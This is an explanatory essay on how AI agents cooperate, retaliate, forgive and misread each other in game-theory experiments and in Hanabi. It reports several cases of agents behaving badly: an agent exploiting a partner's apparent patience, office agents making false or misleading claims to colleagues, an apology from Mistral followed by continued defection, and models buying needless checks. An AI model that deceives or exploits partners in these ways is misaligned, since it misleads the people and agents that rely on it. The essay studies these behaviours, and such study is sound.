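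Contrition repairs an execution error after a single retaliation, but only if A notices its own mistake. It can't repair a perception error, because A did nothing wrong.

Win-stay lose-shift repairs both kinds of error, but the simulated agents learned to exploit it. Against a program that always defects, it averages only half a point a round.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these approaches in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They added the rules to the programs from an earlier computer tournament and had them all play with occasional execution errors. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against programs that had not adapted to errors. Once the other programs had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did better, because it restored cooperation quickly without rewarding exploiters. Win-stay lose-shift did well only alongside certain other programs. These results apply to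 execution errors, which contrition handles well, and would not carry over to a setting where players often misperceive each other.

### Testing whether a move was an accident

In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) instead had the program judge each surprising defection. Their program looks for habits its partner has so far never broken, such as always cooperating after both players have cooperated. If a single move breaks such a habit, the program treats the move as an accident and replies as though the partner had made the expected one. If the partner keeps breaking the habit, the program infers that the partner has changed, discards the habit and learns new ones.

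This test works for both kinds of error, because a misperceived move breaks the pattern just as a slip does. It is simpler than the Bayesian agents described earlier, but it depends on a predictable partner. A partner that plays at random has no pattern to break, and a clever one can cooperate long enough to establish a pattern, then defect occasionally. Each defection that passes for an accident gives the clever partner 2 extra points and leaves its victim with 3 fewer.

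### Forgiveness when players take turns

The best remedy can depend on whether the players move at the same time. Agents in a shared workspace often do something closer to taking turns, since each sees the other's latest change before making its own. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a turn-taking game in which a player can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3. It compares all 26 rules that a program with at most two internal states can follow.

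Win-stay lose-shift can no longer repair errors in this game. After a slip, two copies of it fall into a cycle in which each cooperates on only one turn in three. Tit-for-tat does no better than before. The rule that did best, called Forgiver, responds to a defection by defecting once, then cooperates again whatever the partner does. If A defects by accident, B defects once, A defects once in reply, and both return to cooperation. If B had only mistaken A's cooperation for a defection, the same sequence would follow, without A's initial defection.

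When each player made 100 moves, with errors on 5% of them, two Forgivers scored 174.8 points each. Two tit-for-tat players scored 104.5 and two win-stay lose-shift players 106.5, compared with 190 for a pair that always cooperated. Forgiver did poorly against a program that always defected, losing 36.1 points while the defector gained 148.4. The same defector gained only 24.8 points against tit-for-tat.

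Exploiters still did worse against Forgiver than Forgivers did with each other, which matters when successful rules spread. Zagorsky and colleagues started from 10,000 random mixtures of the 26 rules and let those with higher scores become more common. In 77% of cases, the population settled into a cooperative alliance in which Forgiver made up 82.6% of the players. In another 18%, the population was won by Grim, a rule that cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. The Forgiver alliance won in 33% of cases when cooperation gave the partner 2 points for each point the cooperator gave up, and in 93% when it gave 5. Forgiveness succeeds when cooperation gives the partner much more than the cooperator gives up, and it depends on there being enough other forgiving players to meet.

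### Unforgiving or mistaken?

Researchers can see exactly why a program retaliates by reading its rule, but they can't tell why an LLM agent retaliates from its moves alone. An agent that keeps defecting after an accident may not have realised it was one. Or it may recognise the accident, or expect its partner to cooperate from then on, and still defect to punish the partner or score more points. An agent that misread the accident needs information about what happened, while one that is unwilling to forgive needs different goals or incentives.

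In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's models play ten-round games in which the two choices had the neutral labels F and J. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that first defection. Changing the labels, their order or the units of the payoffs made no difference.

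To find out whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, so ignorance of the opponent's plans can't fully explain its behavior. But the result is not good evidence of a grudge either, because the opponent never retaliated and constant defection therefore scored highest. An opponent playing tit-for-tat would have made a better test of forgiveness, because GPT-4 would have lost points for every further defection.

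In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 only that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round 3. The payoffs had not changed, so the extra sentence must have made the difference. The simplest reading is that GPT-4 could excuse an accident but did not consider that possibility unprompted. It may also have taken the sentence as a hint that the experimenters wanted leniency. Nobody measured what the model believed about the first defection.

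Some other models of that period were more tolerant. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that defected at random, at a rate that varied by condition. They repeated each game 100 times and asked the models factual questions to check that they understood the rules and the game history. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

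These opponents ignored the models' moves, so neither retaliation nor forgiveness could change their behavior. The 30% threshold therefore describes how much random harm two models tolerated, and no echo of retaliation could have developed. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) used a more varied field of 240 established programs and found that language models retaliated but were also generous, and that they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy.

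### How newer models respond to each other

GPT-4's record is a poor guide to how its successors behave. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The newest Google models cooperated until their partner could no longer punish them, then defected. Such a model could seem forgiving mid-game for reasons that have little to do with how it reads its partner.

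A model's cooperation rate does not show how it responds to a defection, so some researchers have tried to identify the rule behind its moves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on simulated games in which players followed one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. The classifier identified the correct rule about 94% of the time when the simulated players made errors on 5% of their moves. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only classifications with confidence above 90%.

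Win-stay lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most often labeled an unconditional cooperator (31.7%), and Mistral Large came closest to an even split, with tit-for-tat slightly ahead at 29.9%. These labels may not describe the rules the models actually follow, though most of the models would recover easily from a mistake if they did. When both players cooperate throughout a game, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift all fit perfectly, so the game doesn't show what the model would have done after a defection. The classifier also had no category for a player that never forgives.

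*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by several of the same researchers, undermines the labels further. They recorded 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five newer models played against itself, compared each agent's moves with the same four rules, and counted the rounds in which the agent departed from the closest rule. At the smallest and largest payoffs, the average ranged from 0.27 rounds in ten for Qwen3 235B to 2.19 for GPT-5.4 Nano. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay lose-shift labels went to games that fitted none of the four rules exactly.

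Han and colleagues also found that in all five models, an agent's own last move influenced its next move more than its partner's last move did, though the difference was small for Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3 cooperated less after its partner had cooperated. An agent that tends to repeat its own moves may keep cooperating after its partner mistakenly defects, so no feud begins. Once it has retaliated, though, the same tendency would keep it defecting after its partner had returned to cooperation. The result would be a run of defections rather than the regular alternation between two tit-for-tat players.

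Even these patterns depend on details that should not matter. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, but it raised Grok 4.20's cooperation rate from 27% to 91%. Each agent was also told to be either cooperative or selfish, and both Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish.

Such sensitivity can grow when models play each other. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same strategic persona in either plain or more descriptive wording. Between two GPT-5.2 agents, cooperation was 98.2% with the plain wording and 23.0% with the descriptive wording, a difference of 75.2 percentage points. Against four fixed programs, the same change in wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. The wording also had a larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when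 they played copies of themselves, but a smaller effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

Retaliation between the agents could produce this amplification, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Both agents had the altered wording in every round, so each was responding to a partner whose prompt had also changed. Of the four fixed programs, only tit-for-tat responded to the model's moves. Ye and colleagues showed that small differences in a prompt can lead to large differences in joint behaviour, but not whether a single wrong move would do the same.

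### One forced defection

A direct test would let two LLM agents settle into cooperation, reverse one move without warning, and record what each agent believed about the cause as they kept playing. Two experiments from 2026 come close to this.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which each agent chooses a number, with higher numbers being more aggressive. In round 6, the experimenters forced one agent's choice up to 5.625. The other chose 5.0 instead of the 4.69 that would have earned it the most, giving up a little profit to punish its opponent. In round 7, the experimenters forced the first agent down to 2.5, a clear concession, and the other chose 3.75, which gives the pair their highest joint profit if both choose it. The second agent retaliated and then made peace, but the experimenters controlled its opponent in both rounds, so the opponent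 could not strike back, and they supplied the concession that ended the dispute.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the prisoner's dilemma. They told two copies of a model how the last round had ended, including cases in which only one had defected. Each copy could then send an apology, and each saw what the other had sent before choosing its next move. In one version, a copy that apologised could also take on part of its partner's penalty.

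After a one-sided defection, apologies that came with such compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude Opus 4.8 or between copies of Mistral Large 3. Mistral sometimes apologised when it was the victim and then kept defecting, even when its opponent cooperated. An experimenter who read only the messages would have mistaken this for reconciliation. The agents had only read about the earlier defection, so the experiment shows how models respond to a reported offence. It cannot show whether a feud would have followed, because each trial ended after one further move.

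### Beliefs that keep a feud going

An agent may also misjudge a partner's overall strategy, not just a single move. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) reports a case in which an agent judged its partner too favourably. The experimenters delayed communication between two agents by five seconds, which slowed any retaliation. One agent defected, met no immediate response, and concluded that its partner had shown "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation". It then defected again to exploit this apparent patience. With shorter delays, the partner could retaliate sooner, and the agents were more likely to fall into chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation. With no delay, fear of immediate retaliation made mutual cooperation more likely.

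Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found the opposite error in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model played 30-round games against five fixed programs and could see the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its written reasoning, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each type of opponent and to each move.

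In almost half of all rounds against tit-for-tat, the model's final guess about its opponent's strategy was wrong. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects, and its probability of defecting rose above one half. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate. This suggests that it defected because it misidentified its opponent, not because it was unwilling to forgive. In about 95% of the rounds where its final guess was wrong, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned that answer.

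These games had no accidental moves. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have started every feud, and it then treated its opponent's retaliation as a sign of a hostile character. Its limited record of past rounds made this mistake easier. Once the opening defection has dropped out of the ten-round record, only mutual defection remains, and Das and Dube note that different types of opponent can then look identical. The model could tell tit-for-tat from constant defection by cooperating once, because tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round, but not by reasoning more carefully about the same ten rounds. With the usual payoffs, cooperating once would lose the model 1 point.

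## What AI agents assume about their partners

An agent's opening move reflects its assumptions about its partner more directly than any later move, because the partner has not yet done anything for the agent to judge. A few words about who the partner is can make the agent more or less cooperative in that move, depending on the model and its other instructions.

### When the partner has the agent's own name

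Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a public goods game and told them they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players get 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points a round instead of 10.

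In the first study, the claim about identity was false. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was playing GPT-4o, its partner was really Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was really playing Qwen3 235B. Some prompts also told the model to put collective welfare first, and others to maximise its own payoff. The table shows how giving the model's own name changed its average contribution per round, in games where both players had the same instruction:

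| Model | Collective | Neutral | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 |

Models with the collective instruction gave less to a supposed copy of themselves, and models with the selfish instruction gave more. Every model except Llama showed a gap of two to three points in the first round, before it had any moves to interpret. The models rarely explained the change. Long and Teplica suspect it came from the thought of facing a partner with the same abilities.

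The name may not explain the whole difference, because the order of the prompts also changed. The instruction to be collective or selfish came before the description of the partner in the unnamed prompts and after it in the named ones. The neutral prompts, which had no such instruction, mostly showed the smallest effects. A second study used reworded prompts, named the partner only once and did not ask for reasoning. The effects for pairs with collective or selfish instructions shrank to between 0.08 and 0.63 points, and selfish Llama and Qwen agents now gave slightly less to a supposed copy.

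Long and Teplica stopped repeating the rules in that study because Sonnet 4 had sometimes read meaning into the repetition. In one game it complained of "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules" and saw a growing emphasis on competition, though the experimenters were only restating the same text each round. The word "reminder" appeared in only 41 of 18,000 rounds, but the game shows that an agent can find a message in a routine act.

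In a third study, each model actually played against three copies of itself. Sonnet 4 agents with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew this, the opposite of the first result. Evidently, a model does not consistently treat its own name as a sign of either a friend or a rival.

### When the prompt gives a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Instead of naming the other player, they told each model how similar it was to that player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. This is weak evidence that the models distrusted their partners, because defecting in a single round earns more points whatever the partner does.

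Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. These cooperation rates are rough because there were only ten trials per score.

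Kundu and colleagues account for the common pattern with a simple model. Let b be the chance that the partner switches its choice whenever the agent does. With the usual payoffs, an agent that considers abandoning mutual cooperation expects 5 points if the partner stays put and 1 if it follows, an average of

5(1 − b) + b = 5 − 4b

This is no better than the 3 points from cooperation once b reaches one half. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their own payoffs. Philosophers dispute the reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the partner's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even when the score was 100%.

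The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. An agent can therefore cooperate with a similar partner without believing that the partner means well, because it expects a selfish player like itself to decide to cooperate too.

The models were bad at judging whether a score deserved this confidence. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone able to insert a false score into a prompt could exploit this.

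Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, different models often gave different answers. When Kundu and colleagues computed similarity from those answers, the agents achieved about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. When each model instead judged the similarity from the other's answers and explanations, the agents achieved 62%. Overestimating helped here because the partner had usually overestimated the similarity too. An agent that did so against a partner that always defected would have lost points.

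### When the agent has a suspicious character

A prompt can also influence what an agent expects of its partner by describing the agent itself. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters for four small open models to play. One character, Tomás, believes people are only nice when they want something. Another, Rui, distrusts smooth talk because someone once deceived him. Each character played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini, which always had the same neutral prompt. The two players talked before choosing to split or steal.

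Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Half the characters were self-interested or emotionally reactive, but a suspicious backstory did not reliably make a model play suspiciously. Ministral 3 and phi4 followed a policy of always splitting in most sessions, while the two Gemma models varied more.

Altruistic and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, while those in an "analytical" group were more likely to exploit their opponent. That group had only two members, one of them a gambler who prefers high rewards to safety, so the result may reflect his taste for risk. The 160 sessions are also only enough for one session per combination of character, model and main temperature setting (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The conversation before each round may also have helped sustain cooperation.

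### Measuring a model's prior

A researcher can also try to measure what a model expects of partners in general, without changing what it knows about a particular one. Economists study trust between people with a game in which a sender receives $10 and passes some of it to a recipient. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the recipient decides how much to send back. The sender breaks even if the recipient returns one-third of what arrives. In a meta-analysis of experiments with people, recipients returned an average of 37.2%, or about $1.12 for each dollar sent.

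A model's prediction of the return depends on any examples in its prompt as well as on its prior. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, separate the two by feeding the model's predictions back to it:

1. Choose a starting return rate, such as 90%.
2. Simulate five transactions in which senders pass on $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so that recipients get $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27. Each dollar received goes back with a probability equal to the current rate.
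3. Show the model the five transactions and ask what fraction a recipient would return in a new one.
4. Make the answer the new rate, simulate five fresh transactions, and repeat for 30 rounds.

Each answer combines the evidence from the five transactions with the model's prior. Only the latest answer passes to the next round, but the prior affects every answer, so the starting rate loses influence. Suppose a model expects a return of 40% and gives this belief as much weight as 25 dollars of evidence. The transactions supply 75 dollars of evidence, so each answer moves, on average, a quarter of the way from the current rate to 40%. A chain that starts at 90% will be near 43% after ten rounds and within 0.2 percentage points of 40% after twenty.

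The average of such a chain matches the average of the prior, but the spread matches only if each answer is a random draw from the model's beliefs. If the model gives its best estimate every time, its prior will look too narrow. In this example, the chain would have a standard deviation of 0.06, while the prior's is 0.10. Yan and colleagues asked for a prediction, so their averages are safer to interpret than the shapes of their distributions.

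The study covered 20 models, with 270 chains for each. Some of the models, but not all, were more pessimistic than the human data warrants. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns than people give, while GPT-4.1's prior came closest to the human distribution. The priors of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each had two separate peaks, consistent with expecting two kinds of recipient.

GPT-4.1's measured prior has some bearing on its behaviour. When the model played the recipient, a calculation based on that prior predicted its returns with a typical error of 0.119, slightly lower than the 0.127 with the human distribution. A prior that treated all return rates as equally likely gave an error of 0.161. The prompt asked the model to play a behavioural economist who studies other players, so the answers may not carry over to a partner that could cause the model a loss.

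Yan and colleagues then described the sender to GPT-4.1 and measured how much it expected a recipient to return:

| Description of the sender | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 18.4% |
| Competent only | 20.1% |
| Warm only | 34.5% |
| Warm and competent | 44.8% |

Competence made little difference without warmth, and only warm senders could expect to get their money back. This suggests that signs of skill alone would do little to make GPT-4.1 generous toward a partner.

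### Charitable explanations

Models tend to explain someone's actions more kindly than people do. The whistleblower experiments by Wu and Shi included a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud within the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. Models rated his possible motives on a six-point scale. When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, and it rated his wish to harm the colleague lower in every version. Four Claude models showed the same tendency. But when the doctor kept quiet, Gemma rated both his sense of duty and his concern for others lower than people did.

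A low rating for malice could mean that the model detects little malice, or that it detects malice but has learned in training to rate it low. To tell these apart, Wu and Shi trained a statistical probe for each motive to detect it in Gemma's internal activity. The training data were 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. The researchers then applied the probes just before Gemma gave its rating.

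Wu and Shi put both measurements on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic:

| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

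For the first two motives, the gap between the reading and the rating is within the margin of error, so Gemma does not appear to have been hiding an accusation. It overstated the two good motives. The probe could detect malice, since the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story said outright that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague. The comparison covers only one fairly small model because Wu and Shi could not read the internal activity of the Claude models.

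An agent whose own work has just disappeared may be less charitable than a model commenting on a story. When Wu and Shi added a grudge to a parallel story about an insurance employee, the share of Gemma's explanations that mentioned a wish to harm rose to between 55% and 93%. An agent that knows its task conflicts with another's has a similar reason to suspect a wish to harm when it finds its edits reverted. Reporting fraud is also something many readers admire, unlike deleting work without explanation. When the insurance employee kept quiet, Gemma mentioned self-interest in all of its explanations, while people mentioned it in 81% of theirs.

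The commentator also loses nothing by being wrong, whereas an agent with work to protect may lock a file even if it thinks malice is unlikely. Wu and Shi did not obstruct their models, so this effect of obstruction on the models' judgement is still a conjecture.

There is firmer evidence that a model's statements about a partner are a poor guide to how it will act. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 build trust, for example through a few turns of friendly conversation. They then gave each model a trust questionnaire designed for couples, let it invest money with its partner, and tested whether its partner could persuade it to change an opinion. Questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the behavioural measures. Friendly conversation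 made GPT-4o report more faith in its partner, and all the trust-building methods made models easier to persuade with the same arguments. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire mainly measured a tendency to give pleasing answers.

### When doubt is reasonable

Suspicion is a bias only if the facts do not justify it. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated an office in which agents often had good reason to doubt their colleagues. Agents acting for Alice and Carol had to divide two tasks between them, one of which meant working with Bob. Both women privately refused to work with him because of his harassment and sexist comments. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private, while another agent pressed them for reasons.

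Of the 135 agents from open-weight models that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 gave a true but misleading reason, and 28 did neither. Taraz and colleagues report that agents doubted each other's stated motives in their reasoning, and in this office those doubts would often have been correct.

Even so, an agent can be right to doubt a stated reason and wrong about the real one. Suppose Carol's agent sees that Alice is not well prepared and concludes that Alice is grabbing the better job at Carol's expense. The agent has then misread an attempt to protect Carol from a harasser. A test of whether agents are too suspicious would have to score these two judgements separately.

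Some agents also got plain facts about a colleague wrong. One GLM-5.3 agent told Carol that she had started that morning by booking a meeting with Bob, when Bob had made the booking. In its reasoning, the agent had noticed the discrepancy and called it "confusing but fine". It then used the false version to argue that Carol had originally wanted the task with Bob.

Friendly offers had little effect. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents offered the other woman a favour, such as reviewing her work, but the recipient cited the offer as a reason for giving way in only one run. The agents may have trusted the offers and still not given way, since neither woman wanted to work with Bob and a favour did not change that. They would have been right to discount the offers, though, because no employee had authorised them.

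In a separate set of runs, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they wanted to avoid Bob. Alice's agent read those messages and then wrote to Carol in 105 runs. In 74 of them it made a cooperative gesture, such as backing her refusal. In 26 it only urged her to take the task with Bob, putting Alice first even though it had read that Carol wanted to avoid him too.

### Checking too much and too little

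Judging whether an agent trusts its partner the right amount requires a standard of correct behaviour. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best decision exactly. In each, a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions one after another, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. The prompt gives the costs and the rules that govern the partner's performance.

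GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B. Most of those six paid to test their partner when the test was not worth the fee. In the 32 scenarios where this was the case, Gemini bought a test in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 needless tests could not have improved any later decision.

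The other needless tests had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 to test a junior colleague's work, although the expected saving was only 0.046. The same models also sometimes skipped tests that were worth buying.

Some models that responded to evidence in the right direction were also too cautious. In one scenario, the best choice was an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and a performance-based one after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose more protection than they needed in both cases, taking the performance-based contract after success and a full guarantee after failure.

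These errors resemble suspicion but may have another cause. The partners were mostly unreliable, not malicious, and a model can buy a useless test because it miscalculates the test's value. Chu and Huang also gave the models the correct probabilities for 24 scenarios, which removed some errors and introduced others. At least some errors therefore arise when the models turn beliefs into decisions, and a more trusting prior would not fix those.

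### Is there a general hostile bias?

The evidence does not show that AI agents assume their partners are hostile. The study that measured attributions of malice most directly found the opposite. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected people to return little money, but people can return little without wishing to harm anyone. Agents can also defect or make needless checks without believing that their partner is hostile.

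An agent may still have a narrower bias, judging others kindly until one of them gets in its way. To test for this, researchers could have a partner obstruct an agent's task with a harmless or helpful act, then compare the agent's explanation and response with those of a second agent that only read about the incident. If the obstructed agent blamed malice more often, the likely cause would be its stake in the outcome.

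## When two agents give the same act different meanings

Two agents can misunderstand each other simply because they learned different rules about what a move means, what counts as fair or how soon a partner should reply. This can happen even when both want to cooperate, neither suspects the other, and every move is carried out as intended.

### One hint, two codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards have five colours and five ranks, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing each colour in order. A player can spend a turn telling a partner which of its cards have a certain colour or rank. The team loses one of its three lives each time someone plays a card out of order. All players share one score, so no one has a reason to deceive the others.

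Hints are scarce, so experienced players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. If a partner points out a green card, you know that it is green. If the two of you have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, you also know that you can play it.

AI agents that train by self-play develop such conventions without discussion, because a copy of the agent learns the same code at the same time. The code can be arbitrary. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents that trained separately by the same method. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other understood it as "play your second card".

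Suppose the fifth colour is white. The partner's first card is a red 1 that the team no longer needs, and its second is a blue 4, though the team has only reached blue 2. The agent hints "white". A copy of the agent would discard the red 1, but this partner plays the blue 4 too early, and the team loses a life. The hint was true and the partner received it correctly. An observer might still blame incompetence or sabotage, unless it considered that the partner had learned a different code.

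Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then compared each agent's average score with its training partner (self-play) and with the other agents trained by the same method (cross-play):

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
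| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but could barely play with each other. Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent judges whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. Hu and colleagues think it helps because it encourages agents to act on facts about the cards.

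A convention also gives meaning to silence, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out. If an agent always warns its partner before the partner discards a valuable card, no warning means the discard is safe. A partner from another team may stay silent without meaning anything by it.

### Removing arbitrary codes

Hu and colleagues explain other-play, their remedy, with a simpler game. You and a stranger each pull one of ten levers without talking. If you pull the same lever, you both score 1 point for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, which works perfectly with the partner they trained with. Two agents that trained separately match only one time in nine, and average 0.11 points.

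Other-play randomly relabels the interchangeable levers for the agent's partner during training. Choosing a 1-point lever now earns 0.11 points on average in training too, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9-point lever, whose label never changes. Another agent trained this way will do the same.

In Hanabi, swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the other-play training method shuffles the colours each agent sees. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a code in which "blue" tells a partner to play its leftmost card. This code fails in training if the partner sees the hint as "red", but a code that treats all colours alike still works. The least compatible agent trained with other-play alone used such a code, in which every colour hint meant "play your fifth card".

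Other-play also helped agents play with people. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an agent trained by both other-play and card prediction, and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so agreement among similar agents was a poor guide to whether people would understand the agent.

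*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes conventions altogether. Its agent interprets every past move as if a random player had made it. A random player is equally likely to say "green" whatever the other cards are, so the agent learns from the hint only which cards are green. But it plans as if everyone will play sensibly from now on, so it still gives useful hints and expects its partner to act on them.

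The agents assume random play only in the past, because an agent that also expected it in the future would have no reason to give hints. In theory, this approach also leads separate training runs to the same strategy, since there are no arbitrary codes to choose between. The resulting agents scored 20.92, about 3 points below the best self-play pairs, which gives an idea of how much conventions are worth.

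Repeating the method can recover some of that value. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, it infers that the partner knows something it doesn't. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues found that, when paired with an agent that imitates human players, level 1 played better than earlier methods and higher levels did better still.

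People seem to use only some of these layers. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often each play should fail given the hints and the visible cards. Players who fail less often than this must be getting extra information from conventions. On the conventions that people and agents both use, people did no better than level 2. An agent from a higher level might therefore read more into a person's hint than the person meant.

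### Do language models understand each other's numbers?

LLM agents share a natural language, so they start with far more common ground than two Hanabi agents. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) removed most of that common ground. In one condition, two copies of a model each sent ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate. The prompt described each agent as cooperative or selfish and included an instruction to send a message, but it gave the numbers no meaning. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.

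With ordinary decimal numbers, all four models mostly repeated a few values, often ones from the payoff table. In a Stag Hunt, each player got 4 points if both cooperated, and a player who defected while the other cooperated got 3. The most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent was ten 4s answered by ten 3s, which occurred in 18 of 50 games. The agent that sent the 4s cooperated in nine of those games and defected in the other nine, so the 4s were not a reliable sign that it would cooperate. They look like an offer to cooperate, and the agent may have meant them that way but reconsidered after seeing the reply.

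The researchers also tested whether agents' choices varied with the numbers they received. In single-round games, they found a statistically significant link in 21 of the 60 testable combinations of model, game, personalities and number format, compared with about three expected by chance. When the prompt asked for random numbers and didn't mention communicating, the link appeared in 23 of 57 combinations. Agents seem to have responded to numbers about as often when the numbers weren't meant as messages. When a computer program generated the random numbers, the link appeared in none of 53 combinations.

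Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that these links are not evidence of a shared code. Some may not even reflect a response to the partner. The second agent saw the first one's numbers before writing its own, and sometimes built on them. In one game, a cooperative agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, and the selfish agent continued it and then defected. The first agent's choice could therefore be linked to the reply because both depended on the first agent's own numbers.

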